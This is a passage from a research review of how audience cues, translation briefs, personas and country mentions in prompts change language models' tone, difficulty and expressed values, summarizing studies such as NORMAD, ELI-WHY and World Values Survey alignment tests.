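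The results could differ from Lai and Li's because of the newer model, the different texts or the small samples. The basic prompts also differed, since the 2024 one already mentioned professional use. In both experiments, however, a single sentence assigning a suitable role did better than the basic prompt. Any test of a brief should therefore include a prompt with only the role. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the role's effect to naming the audience.

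### Briefs across many languages

Merx and colleagues tested briefs of one or two sentences on a far larger scale, in translations from English into more than fifty languages. Each brief described the text's audience, tone and purpose. For "I am glad that you agree", it described a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. Without the brief, a mid-sized open model from Google's Gemma 3 family wrote a stiff French sentence with the formal *vous*. With it, the model switched to the informal *tu* and opened with "Ah, super".

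In the five languages that Merx and colleagues studied most closely, the instructions raised the larger models' scores for "adaptedness" (fit with the intended audience and tone) by an average of 10.2 points out of 100, and their scores for preserving the meaning by 2.6 points. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned the scores, after the researchers had compared its judgments with those of native speakers.

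The judge always saw the instruction, even when scoring a translation made without it. Translations made without it therefore lost points for missing the sarcasm or the friendship, which the model had not been told about. This is a fair test of a brief, which exists to supply such facts. But it doesn't show that the model could already produce the right French and needed only a reminder about the reader's culture, because part of the gain came from information that no translator could have recovered from the sentence alone.

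The language of a brief may matter too, although it made almost no difference to Lai and Li's scores. In *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni had GPT-5.1 translate advertisements and biomedical texts between Spanish and Italian. For Italian advertisements, switching the prompt from English to Spanish changed the output more than twice as much when the prompt was a brief as when it was a bare request. Half of the evaluators were professional translators, and the rest were translation graduates or university teachers. As a starting point for editing, they tended to prefer translations produced from a brief in the target language.

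### Why automatic metrics disagree with human judges

Lai and Li's automatic metrics ranked the four prompts in the opposite order from their annotators. BLEU measures how many short sequences of characters or words a translation shares with a professional reference translation. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn partial credit. Both put the baseline first and the brief last, though the differences were small.

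Lai and Li attribute the brief's lower score to the use of a single reference, which represents only one acceptable way to translate an editorial. If a brief leads the model to a different but equally suitable style, the translation overlaps less with the reference and scores lower. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by scoring the same translations against several professional versions. If it is right, the brief's disadvantage should shrink as the references become more varied.

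Some metrics that need no reference translation still disagree with human readers. Kayano and Sugawara used COMETKiwi, which estimates quality from the source and the translation alone. It gave Google Translate the highest score, 0.830, and the specified GPT-4o version 0.821, while human readers ranked Google last on average. COMETKiwi likely scores literal translations higher because they are easy to match to the source. Yamada's similarity measure also gave higher scores to the versions that kept Hibari Misora's name.

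A low score from such a metric is therefore poor evidence that a longer prompt failed. For example, Fong and Hayashi's evaluation was largely automatic and could easily have missed an improvement in politeness.

However, metrics sometimes detect a change that readers can't see. Replacing Misora with Judy Garland alters what the sentence claims, but a reader without the Japanese text can't tell. Merx and colleagues deal with this by scoring meaning and adaptedness separately. Their native-speaking annotators usually gave similar scores for both, but for 12 percent of the translations the two scores differed by more than 20 points. One Khmer translation received 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

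A language model can score translations for both meaning and adaptedness, but it judges meaning better. Across the five languages, its scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.73 to 0.87 for meaning and 0.54 to 0.82 for adaptedness. Two standard metrics, COMET and ChrF++, reached only 0.27 to 0.62 for meaning. The model is useful for comparing thousands of translations, but a native speaker should still check its scores for tone in Ukrainian and Khmer, where agreement was weakest.

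### Stated norms

A brief describes the situation and leaves the model to work out the appropriate form, while an instruction can name the form directly, for example by requesting formal pronouns. In a separate experiment on formality and grammatical gender, Merx and colleagues found that a plain description of the situation recovered 96 percent of the accuracy that an explicit label provided. The models had also learned conventions specific to each language. For exchanges between strangers online, they used informal pronouns in German but formal verb endings in Japanese.

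This is some of the best evidence that further detail adds little. However, it only concerns the choice of a level of formality, which has few options and which German and Japanese speakers make in nearly every sentence they write. Rarer customs are a harder test because training data contain many examples of this choice and fewer of those customs.

In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built such a test from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource on the customs of different countries. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the Atlas's etiquette norms into 2,633 short stories that cover 75 countries but contain no place names. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show that he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was socially acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

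The prompts varied in how much they told the model. Some named only the country, Egypt, and others added a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. The most explicit prompt stated the rule that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance, which makes "no" the right answer for Michael.

The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers. For each answer, F1 combines how often the model is correct when it gives that answer with the share of that answer's cases it finds. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives the same answer to every story scores about 0.16.

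| Model | No context | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

For GPT-4, naming the country added only 0.05 to the score, while stating the rule more than doubled it, to 0.87. But these results measure different abilities. To use the country's name, a model must know Egyptian table manners and realize that they apply. Given the rule, it can answer correctly just by comparing the rule with the story, so the 0.87 doesn't show how much GPT-4 knew about Egypt.

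The low scores on prompts that name the country are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. About a third of the stories neither follow nor break the norm, and models often failed to answer "neither" for these. Even when given the rule, five of the better models averaged only 42 percent on them, compared with 98 percent for human judges. A model that got every other story right but never answered "neither" could score at most about 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.52 with the country and value, close to that limit, so its score may understate its knowledge of etiquette. Llama 2's drop to 0.17 when the prompt included the country also looks more like the result of repeating one answer than a lack of knowledge.

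Two graduate students doing the same task judged 95.6 percent of a sample correctly when they had the rule. Judges from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6 percent when given only the value and their own country, although they saw just twelve stories per country. The models in the table are now several generations old, and today's would probably score higher. If a newer model still did much better with the rule than with the country, that would be better evidence that naming a country isn't enough.

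Stating the norm made a much larger difference here than in the email study, partly because each NORMAD rule settles the only question the model has to answer. The paragraph about Japanese business etiquette in the email study covered many points, most of which GPT-4.5 had already handled or could miss without upsetting readers. But finding the right rule is the hardest part of the work, and the people who most need help with an unfamiliar culture are the least able to do it.

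### Worked examples

Examples can convey things that are difficult to put into a rule, such as how much warmth a thank-you note needs. Their value depends on what they have in common with the new task. Merx and colleagues compared several additions to a prompt using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a fairly small one, and averaged the scores for adaptedness over five languages:

| What the model received | Adaptedness (out of 100) |
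|---|---|
| Sentence with three fixed examples | 74.2 |
| Five examples with similar content | 77.1 |
| The surrounding paragraph | 71.8 |
| An instruction about audience, tone and purpose | 85.4 |

The similar examples helped much less than the instruction. A program had selected them for being similar in meaning to the new sentence, so they could easily have had a different tone or a different kind of reader. Examples chosen for the relationship between writer and reader might have helped more, but this experiment didn't include them.

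The surrounding paragraph lowered the score, although it often contained clues about the situation. When models first turned those clues into an explicit instruction, they closed up to 80 percent of the gap between the basic prompt and instructions that a person had edited. Evidently, the models used the information more reliably when it was written as a statement about the task.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested examples that were directly about culture. They asked four models whom a robot should help first when it couldn't help everyone. The robot had to choose, for example, between comforting a child and comforting a grandparent, between a larger group and a smaller one, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient. The prompts covered the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, and each was written in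 the local language.

For comparison, the researchers used the Moral Machine Experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. All four populations tended to favor the larger group, the young and people of higher status, but to different degrees. Ng and Kasneci checked whether the models put the countries in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ (tau), takes every pair of countries:

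τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs, including ties

A value of 1 means a perfect match, −1 a complete reversal and 0 no overall relationship. The plain prompt scored 0.051, as did a prompt that added that the robot was in a given country and mainly served local citizens. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the score fell to −0.079. When it included contrasting cultural examples as well, the score rose to 0.319. If there were no ties, that would mean about two in three pairs were in the right order.

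The benefit varied by model, language and type of dilemma. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and DeepSeek R1 improved by more than 0.4 over the plain prompt and Mistral Large by 0.24, but GPT-4o didn't improve at all. Chinese and Japanese outputs gained more than English and Spanish ones. The share of outputs that tracked the differences between countries rose from 31 to 81 percent in dilemmas about status and from 33 to 63 percent in those about age. It fell from 46 to 25 percent in dilemmas about group size, because many models helped the larger group regardless of the country.

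These examples nearly gave away the answer, because Ng and Kasneci worded them to match each country's result in the Moral Machine data, with phrases about a frequent tendency to prioritize the many and cases in which the few might come first. They argue that the uneven gains count against the idea that the examples simply steered models towards the benchmark. But the gains could also be uneven because hints influence some models more than others. The experiment shows that some models can use a description of local preferences, much as GPT-4 could use a stated rule, but not that examples bring out knowledge the models already had.

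Reasoning step by step reduced the models' share of completely one-sided outputs from 59 percent to 27 percent. But without information about which way local preferences lean, the extra reasoning often led to the wrong order. All these tests concern moral choices, so they are only indirect evidence about the tone of a letter.

### Automatically optimized prompts

Researchers can let a program search for a longer prompt instead of writing one by hand. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) did this for survey answers in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. They started with a short persona prompt, "You are a citizen of X", followed by ten questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. They converted a model's answers into a point on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression,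 and measured the model's error as the distance from that point to the country's real position.

The tool DSPy then searched for instructions that reduced the distance between the models' answers and the survey results. It uses a second language model to suggest wordings, tests them and keeps those that score best. Across five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the optimized prompts brought answers closer to the survey results than the handwritten prompt did in most settings.

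Unlike a cue or a brief, the search uses feedback from the people the model is supposed to match, so it works only where such data exist. There is a survey of Japanese values, but no comparable score for every email to a Japanese section chief. A company could collect ratings from its own readers and optimize the prompt against those. A prompt tuned to ten survey questions may not improve politeness. Eren and colleagues call for tests on practical tasks such as summarizing documents.

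### When the extra words pay

The effect of instructions varies widely with the kind of text. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Merx and colleagues' instructions raised adaptedness by 16.5 points in conversations and 14.8 in social media comments, but by only 2.5 in how-to texts. News translations into French, Indonesian and Ukrainian hardly changed. The wording of a conversation depends heavily on who is speaking to whom, while a repair manual can be worded the same way for nearly everyone. Lai and Li's results with editorials suggest that some formal texts can benefit too, perhaps because an opinion piece has a more distinctive voice than a news report.

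The gain depends on how much training data a language has and how elaborately it marks social relationships. Scores rose 20 to 28 points in Japanese and Arabic, which have plenty of data and elaborate forms, and 13 to 16 points in French, Italian and Dutch. Gujarati and Zulu benefited little, so longer prompts may not fully make up for missing training. A prompt can specify which relative deserves a respectful form of address, but a model that writes poor Zulu may not be able to produce the form.

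Instructions can also make small models fail at the basic task. The smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the wrong language or no translation for 45.5 percent of the Javanese texts when given instructions, up from 7 percent without them. It often wrote Indonesian instead, or answered a question that it should have translated. Models with 12 billion or more parameters almost never failed this way, and training the small one on a larger model's translations reduced its failure rate to 4 percent. The problem mainly affects people who run a small model on their own phone or laptop.

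Most users of a large model gain the most by adding facts that the model cannot guess, such as the reader's rank, the purpose of the message, the history between the two people and whether the text will appear in a chat or a contract. The user already knows these facts and can state them in a sentence or two. Adding a role takes just as little text and has worked well in translation.

Rules and examples take more effort to write and carry more risk. They are worth including when the custom is obscure, the message is important or the default output has already gone wrong, provided they come from someone who knows the culture. A model that readily follows a stated rule will probably follow a mistaken or outdated one too. A user who copies a list of Egyptian dining customs from an old travel guide may get a worse letter than one who mentions only that the host is Egyptian.

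## Cues about age, education and expertise

Cues such as "explain this to a child" or "write this for a specialist" are probably the most common audience cues. People use them to control how difficult a text is, whereas a cue about a Japanese supervisor controls how polite it is. A model can easily write shorter or plainer text for a child, but the child may still not understand it. Similarly, the wording of the translated emails changed a lot, but Japanese readers' ratings changed only a little.

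### How readability formulas work

Researchers usually measure difficulty with readability formulas, which estimate it from features that a program can count. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, used five of them to study medical explanations. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

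"Grandmother is making strawberry pancakes" has five words and eleven syllables, so it scores 12.3, the last year of high school. "The spin of a quark can be up or down" has ten words of one syllable each and scores 0.1, roughly kindergarten level. Longer texts give less absurd results because odd words average out, but the formula still doesn't measure meaning. Other formulas use different measures, such as the Dale-Chall score, which counts words that are missing from a list of familiar ones.

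Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula, Dale-Chall, had 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. One summary described a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome". Readers rated it easy (4.05 out of 5), probably because it explained the term as a very serious lung disease. Most of the formulas put it at college level or above because they count long words as difficult even when the text defines them.

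Language models were better judges, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) confirms their advantage on five datasets, although its results for the Flesch formulas vary widely, from 0.15 to almost 0.6. The formulas are therefore a reasonable check on whether a cue changed the wording, but they are poor at showing whether the new wording suits readers.

### Explanations for three levels of education

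*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested cues about education on 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" GPT-4 generated the questions, and the researchers removed duplicates and very specialised ones. They asked four models to answer each question as an expert addressing someone with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The intended readers were all adults. The researchers also collected each model's default explanations.

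The table shows the averages for GPT-4. Flesch Reading Ease uses the same inputs as the grade formula, but a higher score means an easier text.

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No reader named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Share of words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

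GPT-4 wrote about twice as much for graduates as for readers with an elementary education, and used more uncommon words. The cue also had some effect on content, as 64 percent of explanations for graduates described how something happens rather than its purpose, compared with 55 percent of those for elementary readers. Sentence length hardly changed. The average "elementary" explanation needed a high school education on the usual interpretation of Flesch scores, where 50 to 60 is high school level and 30 to 50 is college level.

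Joshi and colleagues call this narrow range "interpretation collapse". The overlap between levels partly reflects the mixture of topics, since an elementary explanation of photosynthesis may well contain longer words than a graduate explanation of flags. Joshi and colleagues also report that default explanations resemble the high school ones on every measure, but this is only partly true for GPT-4. Its default explanations were nearly as short as the elementary ones, and their readability fell between that of the high school and graduate versions.

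The researchers tested whether people could recognise the levels in GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions. Three people judged each explanation without knowing the intended reader, and the majority decided its level. Participants placed about 50 percent of the explanations at the intended level, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing, and assigned most to high school. They correctly placed 79 percent of the suitable explanations that the researchers had found on the web for 40 questions.

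The comparison somewhat favors the human-selected texts. They came from research papers, general websites and a forum for simple explanations, so participants could have recognised the kind of source. GPT-4 was instructed to omit ornamental words because it tended to add details like "playing in the park" to elementary explanations. Those details might have helped people identify the level without making the explanations clearer.

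A further experiment came closer to measuring whether explanations suited their readers. Joshi and colleagues recruited adults with each level of education, including graduates in physics and psychology, and asked them whether an explanation introduced a new concept and connected it to something they already knew. They counted an explanation as informative only if it did both. For "Why is the sky blue?", an answer that mentions the solar zenith angle without defining it would fail with most high school graduates, and one about light hitting little bits of air would tell them nothing new.

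An explanation can apparently seem right for a physicist without containing anything a physicist needs. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that the earlier participants had placed at the intended level, but physics graduates found the graduate version informative for just 19 percent of the questions. The human-selected explanations did better with every group and were about 20 percent more informative on average, although a few sentences may rarely teach a physicist much.

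### Finer distinctions between readers

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4, aiming to let readers adjust an explanation themselves. They gave 16 people, mostly researchers, a chat program with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to differ more. When participants moved the slider down, all of them wanted less jargon, and most also wanted less information and a shorter text.

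The researchers then had models answer 98 scientific questions for five readers at once: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They repeated the test with a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a measure rose at each of the four steps from the first reader to the last. Jargon is the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words, and information is the number of separate facts.

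| Model | Jargon: student to senior researcher | Jargon: child to expert | Information: student to senior researcher | Information: child to expert | Length: student to senior researcher | Length: child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 18 | 32 | 51 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 27 | 14 | 36 | 77 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 60 | 43 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 46 | 80 | 33 | 41 | 87 | 94 |
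| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 47 | 24 | 37 | 99 | 98 |

Length was the only feature that nearly always followed the cue. Panigrahi and August describe GPT-5.1's 51 percent for information as close to chance, but this is too harsh, because five versions in random order would rise at every step only one time in 120. The models clearly responded to the labels, though not precisely enough to support a slider.

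Some of the apparent failures may be good judgment. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student in 95 percent of cases, but more for the senior researcher than for the postdoc in only 28 percent. Postdocs already know the vocabulary of their field, so there is no obvious reason to use rarer words for senior researchers. A longer text also isn't necessarily harder to read. In one pair of answers from Claude, the version for the more senior reader was longer because it explained a technical term in plain language.

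### Medical explanations

Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speak as a physician giving a patient a diagnosis. Their 156 prompts stated the patient's age, gender, education and broad geographical origin, along with an illness such as pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Both models wrote more complex text for more educated patients. Claude's average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 6.8 for patients with a high school diploma or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, while GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2.

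Age accounts for some of this difference. The lowest education group includes all of the study's children, who are eight or twelve years old and make up 12 of the group's 60 prompts. Both models wrote their simplest text for children, so the figures for adults with little schooling are probably higher than 6.8 and 8.3.

The explanations mostly scored at a ninth- to thirteenth-grade level on the five formulas, while health authorities commonly recommend sixth to eighth grade for the public. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations are too complex for many patients. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test any patient's understanding, and a physician can't avoid the long words in "chronic ischemic heart disease".

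The cue affected warmth as well. Patients with a medical degree received less emotionally expressive explanations than patients with a high school education. The ratings came from the same two models, which agreed poorly with each other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is real, it shows how a cue about knowledge can change things that have little to do with knowledge. A doctor who has just learned that they have pancreatic cancer may need fewer definitions, but hardly less sympathy. (Some described users also get less accurate answers, a separate problem.)

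### Simple words and difficult ideas

Models often miss the requested reading level when the intended reader is very young. In *COGENT* (2025), models asked for first-grade texts wrote at a third- to fourth-grade level. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency with prompts like "Answer for 3rd graders". To address it, the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o mini for each of six levels. These versions hit the intended level more often than prompting did, by an average of 36 percentage points.

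Oh and colleagues measured that success mainly with readability formulas, which they had also used to sort the training examples. Adults agreed fairly well with the intended order of difficulty, but no children took part. One participant gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to a clear explanation of a computer networking concept because young pupils "will struggle with the concept itself", a point Oh and colleagues accept. Similarly, a seven-year-old who has never had a job will have little to relate organizational culture to, even if a model describes it in simple words.

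Simpler wording does help when the wording is what makes a text hard to understand. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a Google study, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts on subjects such as law and biology or versions simplified by a model. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. The model had instructions to simplify while losing as little information as possible, so the result supports plain language in general but doesn't show that naming a reader adds anything.

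Choosing the right ideas for a child requires knowing what children find hard, and models may not know this. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The pupils averaged 69 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 97 percent, even though its persona prompt told it to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who might make mistakes. However, a model might know which questions are difficult but fail to get them wrong on purpose. Asking it what share of fifth-graders would answer each question correctly would test that knowledge more directly.

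### When readers signal confusion

A model can gather information about its reader during a conversation. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had 277 people chat with Llama 3.1 70B about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto. Some participants talked to a model with a basic prompt to act as an explainer, and others to one with detailed instructions to keep checking what they understood and to adapt its explanations.

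After someone showed confusion, the complexity of the instructed model's responses fell by 15 percent for sleep and 14 percent for black holes, but rose by 38 percent for Quarto. These figures use the Gunning Fog index, a formula based on sentence length and words of three or more syllables.

This result came from only 14 conversations, which varied widely. The averages for each topic match the overall average only if two of the 14 were about Quarto, so the large increase for that game is weak evidence that models handle games badly. The increase might not even have been a mistake, because someone lost in the rules of a game may need a worked example, and words like "horizontally", "diagonally" and "characteristic" would all raise the index.

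Participants rated the model with detailed instructions as more responsive to them than the basic one (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5), but they did not learn more from it. They answered 74.6 percent of the factual questions correctly afterwards, compared with 75.1 percent in the basic condition. On questions about applying what they had learned, they scored 69.5 percent against 67.0 percent, which was not a significant difference.

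### Expertise on the question at hand

Age and education are rough guides to what someone knows about a subject. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, give the example of a doctoral student in computer science who asks about quantum computing but is a novice in physics. Describing this reader only as a doctoral student would be accurate but would mislead the model about how much physics they know.

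Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, asked people how much they knew about each question they put to a chatbot. The 40 participants, mostly university students, asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and their stated expertise often changed from one question to the next. When the prompt included this stated expertise, average satisfaction with the answers rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. In a follow-up with 16 of the same people and the newer GPT-5.3, satisfaction rose from 3.59 to 4.01.

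In the follow-up, novices' ratings rose by about half a point and experts' by three quarters of a point, while intermediate users' ratings stayed the same. This would make sense if the default answers already suited intermediate users. But the prompt also gave guidance on terminology and detail for each level, so the label alone may not have produced the gains.

Satisfaction is also an uncertain sign of fit, because a novice may well be pleased with an impressive answer that they only half understand. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which classed 64 percent of users as novices and 77 percent of the answers as proficient or expert. Users seemed less satisfied when an answer was below their level, but novices did not seem to mind expert answers. The satisfaction scores were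 a model's estimates, and the pattern is only a correlation.

A user who writes a cue for someone else can often be more specific than "a ten-year-old". A parent who wants an explanation of the tides could write that the child knows the moon goes around the Earth but hasn't heard of gravity. This makes it clear that gravity needs explaining, which the child's age alone would not. None of these studies compared such a description with an age or a level of education.

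## Country cues and whether answers move towards the people named

Naming a reader's country can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone or difficulty. A model might advise a family in Jordan differently from one in Sweden about whether an elderly parent should live alone. Researchers have studied such changes mostly with value surveys. Unlike the studies of emails and explanations, these surveys provide a record of how large numbers of people in the named country answered the same questions that the model receives.

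### Value surveys as a target

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people around the world the same questions, such as how important God is in their lives, whether most people can be trusted and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. To test a model, researchers give it the same questions and answer options, with and without the name of a country. They check whether naming the country brings the model's answers closer to those of people who live there.

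Many researchers plot the results on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which Eren and colleagues used to optimize prompts. The map condenses the answers to ten survey questions into two scores per country. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, obedience and family ties, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, political participation and quality of life. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes explain about 71 percent of the variation between societies. Countries that lie close together have similar average answers, and no part of the map is better than another.

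A close match on this map is weak evidence that a model writes well for a country's people. A survey answer has no greeting or tone, and an email to a Japanese supervisor doesn't need to express the supervisor's opinions about national pride. Survey results are more relevant to advice, opinion pieces and other texts whose content depends on what people value.

### An influential early test

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the map's ten questions. Each model answered first as an average human being, then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. When no country was named, the models' answers were most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

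| Model | Average distance by default | Average distance with the country named | Countries and territories that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country improved alignment for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories with the three later models. This percentage doesn't measure how large the improvement was. Alignment improved for about as many countries and territories with GPT-3 as with GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-3's average distance fell by less than a third as much.

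The effect of naming a country varied widely. With GPT-4o, the distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The default answers already matched the Finns' almost exactly, so nearly any change would have made them worse. Naming Finland moved the answers by at least 2.23 units, the difference between the distances from Finland before and after.

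Tao and colleagues used a persona prompt, although people often cite their study in support of audience cues. They told the model to answer as a Jordanian, not that a Jordanian would read the answer. They recommended cultural prompting largely for people who use English at work and want to convey their own values rather than American ones, whereas an audience cue serves the reader's expectations. A Jordanian employee writing to an American client might want both, and would then need to name Jordan as the writer's country and the United States as the reader's.

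Eren and colleagues' handwritten persona prompt reduced the average distance for five open-weight models by 0.8 to 1.4 units, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. A persona can also change the answers without specifying a nationality. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), the same models answered as accountants, nurses and members of 232 other occupations. Their answers mostly stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map, but they were more secular when the models answered as risk analysts and auditors than as theologians. A role added to improve a translation might therefore also influence the values the model expresses.

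Positions on the map are also less exact than two decimal places suggest. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) changed only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative. This moved one small model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, more than twice the average improvement for any model in the table. Another small model hardly moved. Across twelve models, the noise from rewording and repetition exceeded the differences between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

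Those figures make it risky to rank models by their distance from a country using a single prompt. They concern differences between models, so they don't overturn the finding that naming a country matters. Tao and colleagues also averaged over ten wordings for every model except GPT-3, which removes some of the noise.

### Four ways to mention a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the way a prompt introduces the country matters. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 language-country pairings, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico.

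One prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The other three each added a line, which in English was "I am from Kenya" for the user cue, "Answer as if you are from Kenya" for the persona prompt and "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" for the forecasting prompt. The user cue is the closest of these to an audience cue, though it isn't quite one.

Wedgwood and colleagues scored how far an answer moved separately from whether the move was useful. Let *B* be the model's answer to the English question with no country named, *R* its answer to the prompt under test, and *H* the distribution of answers among the country's survey respondents. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1.

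shift = *d*(*R*, *B*)

alignment gain = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

When the answer options have an order, *d* depends on how many people would have to change their answer to match the model's, and by how many steps. When the options have no order, *d* is the share of people whose answer differs from the model's.

Suppose that 40 percent of a country's people strongly agree with a statement, 30 percent agree, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree. A model that answers "disagree" by default is on average 0.40 away from them. If a prompt changes its answer to "agree", the shift is 0.33 and the distance falls to 0.27, for an alignment gain of 0.13. If the prompt instead changes it to "strongly agree", the most popular answer, the shift doubles to 0.67 but the gain halves to 0.07.

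Even the best possible answer leaves a gap of 0.27, because the people disagree and the model can choose only one option. Alignment gains will therefore look small on this measure, and a perfect score is impossible on any question where people in a country disagree.

In the table, each cell gives the shift followed by the alignment gain.

| Model | Language only | User cue | Persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
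|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 / −0.034 | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

With the user cue, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 but came only 0.007 closer to those of the country's people. With the forecasting prompt, they moved by 0.261 and came 0.073 closer. Answers can't come closer by more than they move, so dividing the second number by the first gives the share of the movement that was useful, which is about 4 percent for the user cue and 28 percent for the forecasting prompt.

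The user cue may not have caused all of the movement that brought answers no closer to the people named. Every shift is measured from the answer in English, and asking in the local language by itself moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137. Any change to a prompt might also move the answers somewhat, so an irrelevant cue is a useful control.

The instructions at the end of the prompts also matter, because every prompt, including those asking for forecasts, told the model to pick the option that best matched "your view" if it wasn't sure. Someone who mentions being from Kenya and then asks for the model's view hasn't asked for a Kenyan one. GPT-5.4 had evidently learned something about the values of the people named, because it could predict them fairly well. But it didn't give those values as its own answer when a user mentioned living in the country concerned, and perhaps it shouldn't have.

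The other models mostly followed the same order, with the user cue weakest and the forecast strongest. Claude was the exception. Its shift grew from 0.150 to 0.209 depending on how the prompt mentioned the country, but its alignment gain stayed at 0.018 or 0.019, so the larger shift didn't bring its answers closer to the country's. The user cue moved Qwen's answers slightly away from the country's. Gemini had the highest gain from forecasting, but it gave a usable answer to only 79 percent of those questions, largely because it often refused to answer in Arabic.

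### Which topics and countries improved

Alignment in GPT-5.4's forecasts improved most on questions about religion and science, with a gain of 0.187, compared with 0.111 on questions about work and economic fairness. The individual questions with the largest gains included those on belief in God, freedom versus security, and the environment versus economic growth. Alignment improved much less, and in some cases got worse, on questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and holding officials accountable for corruption.

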